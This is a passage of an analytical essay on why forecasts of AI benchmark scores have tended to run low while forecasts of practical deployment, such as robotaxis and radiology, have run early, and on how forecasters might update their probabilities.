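The most useful evidence is what forecasters wrote before they knew the results. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words in which LEAP panellists explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that came with the AI Digest survey. Later accounts, such as Todd's, are weaker evidence because forecasters who know the result can easily misremember why their forecast was wrong.

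### Percentage points and log-odds

Todd says he did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%. Most benchmarks contain problems of varying difficulty. A system that improves steadily gains few marks at first, because most of the problems are far beyond it. It gains marks quickly once it can do problems of average difficulty, then slowly again when only the hardest are left. Its score therefore follows an S-shaped curve. Converting the score *p* to log-odds turns that curve into a straight line:

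logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The logit of 2% is −3.89 and the logit of 4% is −3.18, a step of about 0.71. A step of that size covers a different number of percentage points elsewhere on the scale.

| Score before | Score after a step of 0.71 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 2 |
| 10% | 18.5% | 8.5 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |

Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. A forecaster who adds two points a year will expect 14% five years later, while one who adds 0.71 to the log-odds each year will expect about 60%.

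Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the same mathematics to combine results from several tests. In its model, a system of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones, and σ is the inverse of the logit. If ability rises at a steady rate, so do the log-odds of a correct answer to each question. This is only approximately true for a benchmark with questions of mixed difficulty.

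Thinking in percentage points may explain some of Todd's errors, but not the largest miss in Steinhardt's contest. The forecasters expected the score on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% in successive years, gains of about 6, 8, 10 and 21 points. In log-odds, those gains are 0.67, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.88, which is fairly steady progress. Whatever method they used, the forecasters had allowed for the S-curve but underestimated the pace. By June 2022 the score had risen by 2.6 in log-odds, almost as much as they expected over the whole four years.

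Scores also move in jumps. When OpenAI announced o3, the best reported score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 24%, an increase of 2.7 in log-odds. Over the following year it rose to 40.7%, an increase of only 0.8, or 1.1 if we start from Epoch AI's own lower score for o3. Anyone who assumed the first jump was the normal pace would have forecast far too high a score.

#### Near the ceiling

The logit assumes that a perfect system would score 100%. If some problems have wrong answers or faulty tests, the real maximum is lower, and log-odds forecasts made near the top will be too high. Guessing causes a similar problem at the bottom. For one benchmark, Epoch AI corrected for both before fitting its model:

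corrected score = (raw score − score from guessing) / (maximum − score from guessing)

On MMLU, random guessing scores about 25%. GPT-3's 44% is therefore a corrected score of about 25%, if the maximum is 100%.

The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, possibly because forecasters overlooked a ceiling on the score. According to Epoch AI, some respondents noted that o3 had already scored 72% and argued that scores rise quickly on the steep part of the S-curve. But the curve is steepest at 50%, so progress in percentage points should already have been slowing. The median forecast of 88% was a step of 1.06 in log-odds from o3's 71.7%. Epoch AI later found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. If 87% is the maximum, the same step gives a score of 81%, and the best system reached 80.9%. The close match is partly luck, and 87% is not a proven limit. Still,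 the respondents may have been right about how much AI would improve and wrong about how many of the problems could be solved.

Forecasts can also be too low when they treat the limits of existing models as limits on future ones. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a researcher ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times and estimated that it would never solve more than 50% of the problems in total, even with more attempts. All the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved 57%, and the researcher guessed that running those same models repeatedly would not reach 70%. Newer models have since scored 94%, although on a corrected version of the problems.

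### Averaging an old trend with a new one

Todd's other explanation is that he underestimated the pace of progress. In early 2025, AI had recently begun to improve faster, and it was unclear whether this would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also thinks he gave too little weight to the chance that progress would accelerate further.

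Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the yearly rise in the best score on its Capabilities Index nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 points to about 15. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024.

A forecaster who averaged the two rates on the index would have expected 11.5 points a year. After one year her forecast would be 3.5 points too low, which is less than three months of progress at the faster rate. Averaging can therefore explain a modest miss in a forecast for the following year and a larger one in a forecast for 2030. It can't explain the 2022 MATH result, which came almost two years before the acceleration.

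The evidence for the acceleration is good but has limits. Epoch AI's researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures of ability, then checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, the best fit was two separate lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. The index is also unreliable for models from before 2023, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the index switched to a new statistical method in November 2026, which may change the older estimates.

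Forecasters had reasonable grounds to doubt that the fast trend would last. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* says that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them more time to think. Companies could not keep multiplying that time without many more chips, so analysts came to expect slower gains. A forecaster who thinks two trends are equally likely can sensibly put her median between them, but her range should be wide enough to include both.

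Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 gave less than a 20% chance to a result that required only that progress continue at its 2025 pace. According to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), the best model in mid-January had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because the recent trend might be faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. But Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the doubling time during 2025 at roughly 3.5 months. At that rate, five hours becomes about 54 hours in a year, which is above her 80th percentile.

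METR soon estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra raised her guess for December to more than 100 hours. The 12-hour estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra based her new guess partly on the fact that the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. Each of the 19 would take a person more than eight hours.

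### Underestimating spending and new methods

Bigger training runs usually produce better models, so someone who expects spending to grow slowly will tend to expect slow progress too. The participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated both the growth in spending and the benchmark scores. The first error may have contributed to the second, but the fact that they occurred together doesn't prove it.

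Forecasts of spending, by contrast, can be too high. State of AI Report's *Predictions* describes a 2023 forecast that somebody would spend more than $1 billion to train a single model. The report marked it as a miss a year later, and spending passed that level only afterward.

Underestimating spending also matters less to forecasters who simply extend past scores. Those scores already reflect years of rapid growth in spending, so these forecasters are assuming, knowingly or not, that the growth will continue. The error matters most to people who predict scores from their causes, or who lower a trend because they think the money will run out.

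Steinhardt's forecast for June 2023 shows how easily a forecaster can leave out a cause. He had listed the likely sources of improvement on MATH in advance, and *AI forecasting two years in* reviews that list. He had allowed for larger models but forgotten that companies also train them on more data. He expected only some of the listed improvements to happen, but most did. He also overlooked a reason for slower progress. The model that set the new record received 1.5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of extra mathematical training, while the previous record-holder, Google's Minerva, had received 26 billion. These omissions partly cancelled out, and his median forecast for MATH was slightly too high.

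New methods are harder to allow for than spending because past data may show no sign of them. A commenter on *AI forecasting one year in* recalled that when the contest began, the only published MATH results came from models that neither wrote out their reasoning step by step nor took the most common of several answers. Minerva did both and scored 50.3%. The forecasters could not have been expected to predict these specific techniques, but they could have allowed more for the chance that new methods would raise scores.

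Reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, had a similar effect from 2024. The developer gives a model many problems, checks its answers automatically, and adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. This is easiest in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can mark the answers. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which progress accelerated are mostly in those subjects, and warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

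The fourth measure supports that warning. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused on training models for these conditions, and scores have risen along a single straight line. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend.

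### A habit of expecting little change

Expecting little change is often a good way to forecast world events. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, across the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. People who become superforecasters on questions like these have learned to distrust predictions of sudden change. On the MATH benchmark in 2021, though, forecasting no change would have meant predicting a score of 6.9%.

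The LEAP panel's written reasons show this habit. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises the reasons panellists gave for their forecasts of whether AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem. Many who gave low probabilities pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Most of those who gave high probabilities ignored that base rate or thought AI made it irrelevant. They often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one. One expert instead cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

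A base rate for human mathematicians is a poor guide to AI if AI's ability is changing quickly. But some of the low forecasts were better justified, because the Clay Institute's two-year wait made an official solution by 2027 almost impossible however good AI became.

Superforecasters do not expect slow change in everything. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gives a 40% chance that a Millennium Prize Problem will be solved by 2030, about twice the panel's median. He thought the base rate was even lower than others did, because the problems had been open for about a century on average, but he was persuaded mainly by a statement from DeepMind. On another LEAP question, superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of sales of recently approved drugs by 2040, while experts expected 25%.

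In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. A general dislike of bold forecasts can't explain so large an overestimate. It also doesn't explain the errors of people like Todd and Cotra, who expected rapid change and still forecast too little of it. Superforecasters may instead have lacked specific knowledge of AI or followed one another too closely. A commenter on Planned Obsolescence suspected the latter after talking to several of them, but that is only an impression.

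### Out-of-date information

Some forecasters were predicting results that other people already knew. A participant in both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament said in a comment on *AI forecasting two years in* that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. OpenAI published that score in March 2023, and it was still the record when Steinhardt's question closed in June. A delay of many months hides much of the progress that someone forecasting only a year ahead is trying to predict.

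The same participant recalled that Hypermind displayed the current best score beside each question, and suspected that this led uninformed people to make lower forecasts, closer to that score. Another reader wondered whether some of Hypermind's forecasts for 2023 were old ones that nobody had updated.

Forecasts can also be too low because they start from a figure that is too low. The AI Digest survey first gave 55% as the best score on SWE-bench Verified, and its organisers replaced this with o3's 71.7% several weeks after the survey opened. Epoch AI found that some respondents had reasoned from the lower figure. A respondent who expected the same rise of 1.06 in log-odds would forecast 78% if she started from 55%, and 88% if she started from 71.7%. The error is worse for quantities that grow exponentially. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a measurement six months old is about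 a third of the current value.

Forecasters can also overreact to new information. The Epoch AI analyst who wrote about the survey now thinks his FrontierMath forecast was too high partly because he reacted too strongly to o3, and that many respondents made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

### Tests that researchers build to be hard

Researchers design benchmarks to contain problems that current AI can't do, because a test that every model passes would not distinguish between them. Most models did little better than guessing on MMLU when it appeared in 2020. *AI forecasting one year in* reports that when Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. A score of 7% on MATH partly reflects the researchers' choice of problems as well as AI's mathematical ability, since harder or easier problems would have given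 a different starting point.

Once a benchmark becomes well known, developers start working to raise their scores on it. Respondents to the AI Digest survey noted that many laboratories trained their models specifically to do well on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI adds that Anthropic often puts this score first in its announcements, and that some people's job is to raise it. On RE-Bench, the respondents with the highest forecasts expected developers to target such tasks and thought that quick feedback would help. Many of those with the lowest forecasts gave little reason for them, and one called their own answer a naive guess.

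Some of the low forecasts came from judging a test by how hard it looks to a person. Respondents who expected slow progress on Cybench tended to say that it was difficult. They didn't explain how that led to their number, or extend the existing trend. On OSWorld, they argued that language models were poor at interpreting what is on a screen, but a model can do much of the test by typing commands, without using the screen as a person would. The analyst's forecast for FrontierMath was too high. He thought 75% was reasonable because about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, but those levels did not reliably show which problems AI could solve.

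Benchmarks also need answers that are easy to mark, which favours the tasks that reinforcement learning improves most. Cotra noticed a similar effect in her forecasts for 2026. Planned Obsolescence reports that by August, AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. It was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics but roughly on schedule in making videos and organising events. She had chosen the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which she thinks also made them easier for AI.

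But a difficult test doesn't guarantee rapid progress. The distorted images in Steinhardt's contest were also hard for the models of 2021, but forecasters overestimated progress on them. Developers must also want to improve at the task and have a method that works.

### Which errors fade with experience?

Forecasters can learn to use log-odds in an afternoon, and survey organisers can check their starting figures on the day they publish a question, so these errors should become rarer. Todd says that he had corrected his mistakes about log-odds and the new trend by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts improved afterwards. The superforecasters' habit may take longer to change, because they need to see many AI questions resolve before they can learn when the habit misleads them.

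Averaging trends is harder to give up because the problem returns whenever the pace changes. In January 2026, Cotra knew about the earlier misses and the faster trend, yet her forecast was still too low. Some people she respected had told her that her predictions for the year were too bold. Two models exceeded the Redwood Research author's expectations at the end of 2025, and after he had seen them, Claude Opus 4.6 did so again. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has recently doubled in speed, forecasters must again decide how much weight to give a trend with only a year of data.

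Researchers will also keep replacing tests that AI has mastered with ones it fails. Each new benchmark will start with a low score and little history, as MATH did when forecasters underestimated how much its scores would rise. Once the best score on a benchmark passes about 70%, a forecaster who expects the earlier pace to continue is more likely to forecast too high a score, because the remaining problems may be unusually hard or faulty.

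## Why has practical use so often come later than predicted?

Most forecasts underestimated how quickly AI test scores would rise, but forecasts of what AI would do in everyday life have more often been too early. For example, several companies named the year they expected to have driverless cars on the road, and the cars arrived later than they predicted.

| Who and when | Target | Due | What happened |
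|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | Ride-hailing cars without steering wheels, in large numbers | 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their driverless-car venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| General Motors, November 2017 | A driverless taxi service in large cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened to the public in 2022; GM stopped funding it in December 2024 |
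| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 new cars, enough for about a million trips a day | About 2022 | About 51,000 trips a day in California in September 2026 |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | Tesla opened a small service in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. By September 2026 it served 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it completed 1,528,823 rides in California, its busiest month there so far (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

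Someone who predicted in 2016 that the public could hail a driverless taxi somewhere by 2021 was right. The companies were wrong about how quickly the service would spread. If Waymo gave as many rides in its other cities combined as in California, its total would be about 100,000 a day, a tenth of what it had planned for. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis was further off. He was counting cars customers already owned, which Tesla would turn into taxis with a software update, so he treated the software as the only obstacle and as almost finished.

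### Radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten.

Hospitals have kept hiring radiologists. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016, to more than 400. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology in 2025, according to an article by Deena Mousa in the magazine Works in Progress. Hinton told the Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only analysing images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

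Besides reading images, radiologists decide which scan a patient needs, supervise the scanning, and discuss results with patients and other doctors. Mousa cites a study in which they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI took over all of that, the other 64% would remain, so the same staff could handle at most 1/0.64, or about 1.56, times as many patients. Hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if demand for scans grew by less than 56%, and demand tends to rise when scans become quicker and cheaper.

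Responsibility for mistakes also slows adoption. In the United States, a doctor normally signs the report on a scan and can be sued over a missed tumour, so a hospital that removes the doctor has to find someone else to take on that risk. Regulators can stop a service after a single accident. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. Cruise's owner, GM, abandoned the robotaxi business 14 months later.

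### Rare cases and long tasks

A driverless car can complete hundreds of demonstration trips without trouble and still be less safe than a person, because serious accidents are so rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND worked out in 2016 how far a fleet would have to drive to settle the question. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars were exactly as dangerous, the chance of their driving *n* miles without a death would be

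*P*(no deaths) = e^(−*rn*), with *r* = 1.09 / 100,000,000

That chance falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance, and a single death along the way would mean driving further.

A similar problem affects AI agents that carry out long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a task has 100 steps that must all be right, its chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To reach 90% it needs to get about 99.9% of steps right, which means making a tenth as many errors.

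This calculation assumes errors are independent, which they rarely are. If an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half, it still averages 99% per step, but it completes all the tasks in the first half and 13% of those in the second, or 57% overall. Agents can also notice and correct their mistakes. An agent that catches nine in ten errors before they do harm has an effective success rate of 99.9% per step. The 37% is therefore often too low, although later steps can be harder than earlier ones because the agent has more to keep track of.

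The reliability that customers demand can matter as much as the length of the task. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* notes that real tasks often require a success rate of 95% or higher, while METR's best-known figures are for 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. If the chance of failure were the same in every minute of work, its 95% horizon would be its 50% horizon divided by 13.5, or less than five minutes.

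### What the tests leave out

METR acknowledged in its original paper that its tasks differ from ordinary work in several ways, as Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph*. A computer can score every task. No task involves other AI agents, few require the careful use of a limited resource, and few carry a severe penalty for mistakes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that tasks in real workplaces often depend on one another and on other people. The goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is good.

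Physical work resembles the tests even less. METR estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models continued to improve quickly at work that a computer can check but did worse on tasks that required judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

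### Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues that the gap between tests and real work is much larger than forecasters assume. He compares projections from METR's chart, using the 80% time horizon, with results that OpenAI and Google have published about their own researchers' use of AI.

| Company | Tasks inside the company | Projection from METR's chart |
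|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | 33 times as long, or about 9 hours |
| Google | 9 minutes | 41 times as long, or about 6 hours |

Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length by a factor of more than 100. The projections in the table are his estimates, not METR's measurements. They rely on a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon.

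The two sides of the comparison also measure task length differently. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist working in a familiar field might be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would leave a gap of only three to four times. Naam argues that this difference is too small to explain his results. He also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for vague or impossible requests and for faults in the tools the AI used.

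OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that over the previous six months, more than half of agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged whether an agent had done what a researcher asked, and OpenAI excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain. Task length was an estimate of how long a person would take.

#### Is the gap growing?

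A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which would take about 20 months if AI's performance on real work doubled every four months. Naam's more important claim is that this performance is improving much more slowly than projected, so the gap keeps growing.

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives some support to both sides. Between March and October, agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles, these figures imply that the 50% time horizon rose from roughly 50 minutes to a little over two hours. That is a doubling about every five months, which is not far from METR's trend. By the same estimate, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16.

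The 80% figures are less certain, because they come from extending the line to tasks much shorter than those in the data. Still, they suggest that agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Naam's conclusion about slow growth therefore depends heavily on his choice of 80%.

Changes in the tasks researchers give agents could also distort the trend. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from researchers delegating different tasks. But if researchers give agents harder work as they come to trust them, the success rate could understate how much the agents have improved.

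#### Useful without being reliable

Agents can be worth using even if they succeed less than 80% of the time. If a researcher delegates a three-hour task and spends ten minutes checking the result, a 46% success rate saves about 73 minutes on average (0.46 × 180 − 10). The saving disappears if checking takes more than 83 minutes, which can happen. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished may contain errors that take people a long time to correct.

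OpenAI's researchers evidently think the agents are worth the trouble. In an internal poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model.

The main evidence against Naam's wider conclusion is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from this finding puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. Naam replies that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending appears to explain much of the acceleration.

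Both findings could be true. METR estimated how fast the company's models improve, while Naam looked at how often an agent finishes a task unaided. Researchers who run many unreliable agents at once and discard the failed attempts might still work much faster than before.

### More code, slightly more software

Even when AI makes one part of a job much faster, the final output may rise much less. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who had adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not, and measured coding activity in commits, which are saved changes to a project.

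Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work by themselves brought it to 180%. But the same developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps in four large app marketplaces and no increase in total app use.

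They attribute the difference to the human work that still has to happen before a release, such as deciding what to build and checking it. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. That is low. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 means

output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

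where *A* is the work AI does and *H* is the work people do. If both start at 1 and *A* rises to 2.8, an increase of 180%, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited amount of AI work would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but they show why a forecaster who multiplied software output by 2.8 would have been far too high.

OpenAI's agents are similarly uneven. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve the company's models to users. A team that automates monitoring still needs people for the other two kinds of work.

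AI tools also benefit some users more than others. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study that estimated AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, yet only the experienced ones became more productive. Usage rates would therefore have been a poor way to predict who benefited.

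### Adoption by firms, and the exception of revenue

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share that said they did rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to results that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. Older figures, such as 3.7% in September 2023, come from a narrower question about using AI to produce goods or services, so comparing them with the newer ones exaggerates the growth. The share would reach 50% in a little under five years if it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, or in a little over three if it followed an S-curve. The survey doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI, since a firm that tries a chatbot once counts the same as one that has reorganised around AI.

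Many economists expect this kind of delay. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the American economy. The average economist gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The moderate scenario includes driverless taxis that can go anywhere a human driver can. Yet every group's median forecast for annual economic growth was only 2.5%, compared with about 2% in typical official and private forecasts. Economists cited slow adoption, infrastructure shortages and the history of earlier technologies. Experts' disagreement about the long run was mostly about how capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

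Revenue is the largest exception to the pattern of late practical use. AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than most forecasters expected, even though it depends on people choosing to pay for AI. Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who consider AI a normal technology prefer to look at market indicators. Revenue is one such indicator, and by that measure the forecasters who expected slow growth were wrong.

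Revenue can grow quickly without wide adoption if a small number of customers spend a lot. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026 at the company's list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. If 100,000 programmers elsewhere paid for as much, their spending would add up to $60 billion a year. Customers can also buy AI before knowing whether it will increase their output, as many developers in Demirer and colleagues' study may have done.

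Fast growth does not necessarily continue. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus mocks a projection that Anthropic will have $2 trillion in revenue in 2030, comparing it to expecting a baby that doubles its weight in four months to keep doubling until college. However, the projection already assumes a sharp slowdown. Anthropic's annualized revenue, about $65 billion in mid-2026, would have to slightly more than double each year until the end of 2030, which is far slower than its recent growth.

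The LEAP panel also underestimated how much AI would be used at work by the end of 2025. Its forecast covered people working with AI's help, which is probably also where most of the industry's revenue comes from. Musk's robotaxis and Hinton's advice about radiologists, by contrast, depended on AI replacing the person entirely.

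## If forecasts keep moving one way, should forecasters correct in advance?

Since 2021, most forecasts of AI test scores have underestimated how fast they would rise, and most expected dates for general AI have moved earlier. A forecaster who notices this might wonder why she should wait for the next surprise before changing her forecast.

Probability theory gives part of the answer. The probability someone states today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, weighting each by how likely she is to reach it. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035. She thinks it 80% likely that next year's models will impress her so much that she will say 60%, and 20% likely that they will disappoint her and she will say 10%. Her average forecast next year is

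0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%

so she should already be at 50%.

The rule applies to the average of her future forecasts, not to their direction. Once her forecast is at 50%, she still has an 80% chance of raising it by 10 points, but the 20% chance of lowering it by 40 balances this. People who usually revise upwards are therefore not necessarily making a mistake.

The rule also limits how likely a forecaster can think a large rise in her own probability is. If she is at 10%, she can give at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 20%, because a 50% chance of being at 20% already contributes 10% to her expected forecast. In general, the chance that a probability will grow *x*-fold can't exceed 1/*x*. Ajeya Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% between 2020 and 2022. In 2020 she could consistently have given such a rise a chance of up to 15/35, or 43%, so one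 revision of this size is weak evidence of an error.

### Median dates follow no such rule

Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after *n* years is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below half after 14 years. At the end of 2026, a forecaster who knows this gives 2040 as her median date. If AGI hasn't arrived a year later, the median wait is still about 14 years, so she says 2041. Her date moves back a year for every year that AGI doesn't arrive, even though she has made no error.

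Her probability for a fixed year does follow the rule. At the end of 2026, she gives AGI about a 51% chance of arriving by the end of 2040. There is a 5% chance that it arrives within the next year, which would raise her forecast to 100%, and a 95% chance that it doesn't, which would lower her forecast to just under 49%. The weighted average is still about 51%.

A forecaster can also expect her median to move earlier without having made a mistake. Suppose she thinks AGI will come in either 2030 (45% likely) or 2060 (55% likely), so her median is 2060. If she will learn next year which date is right, there is a 45% chance that her median will move to 2030. She should therefore expect it to move 13.5 years earlier on average, even though her probabilities are consistent.

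Median forecasts that keep moving to earlier dates therefore don't prove that forecasters should have revised them sooner. To find out, we would need to know what probability they gave, in each forecast, to arrival by the same fixed year.

### Carlsmith on vivid evidence

Joe Carlsmith (2023) argues in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that people often don't use everything they know about how next year's models will change their minds, though few could say what the change will be. He writes about the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, but his argument also applies to forecasts of AI progress.

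When a model such as GPT-4 comes out, many people try it and become much more worried about AI. That makes sense if they didn't expect it to be so good. But some of them had expected AI to improve about that fast, so they learned little from the model. Carlsmith thinks their earlier belief was too abstract to affect their judgement. He compares them to people who have always known they will die, but only take it in when a doctor shows them the scans.

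In his example, someone thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". Asked now, she guesses that the chance of catastrophe would be 20% with such a model and 10% with a weaker one, which makes 18% overall. But if she actually used the scary smart model, she would say 50%. If she had foreseen this reaction and trusted it, she would have answered 42% today.

Carlsmith believes he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that anyone would build sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI were built. When he imagined facing it, he expected to be far more worried than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

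The response to METR's November report on Anthropic may be another case. Zvi notes that six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Anyone who believed that figure could have made part of the revision then. But according to Zvi, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the result was not obvious to everyone who followed the subject.

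### Objections

Carlsmith's method works only if a person's later judgement is better than her present one. Someone with a fear of flying knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate today. Carlsmith accepts this and says that whether to trust a later self is a matter of judgement. He usually trusts his, who will have more information.

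*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they will revise their forecasts too much after an ordinary product launch and too little after a real breakthrough. Someone who adjusted a forecast in advance to match those expected reactions would copy both errors.

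Another objection is that a forecaster may already have allowed for the revisions she expects. In an example Katja Grace suggested to Carlsmith, you are in a boat heading down a river and think it 80% likely that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, you think it 10% likely to be big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign after one mile. You expect to see no sign and become more worried, but your risk will rise only to 10%, and your 8% estimate already includes that possibility. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe can expect to worry somewhat more as it approaches.

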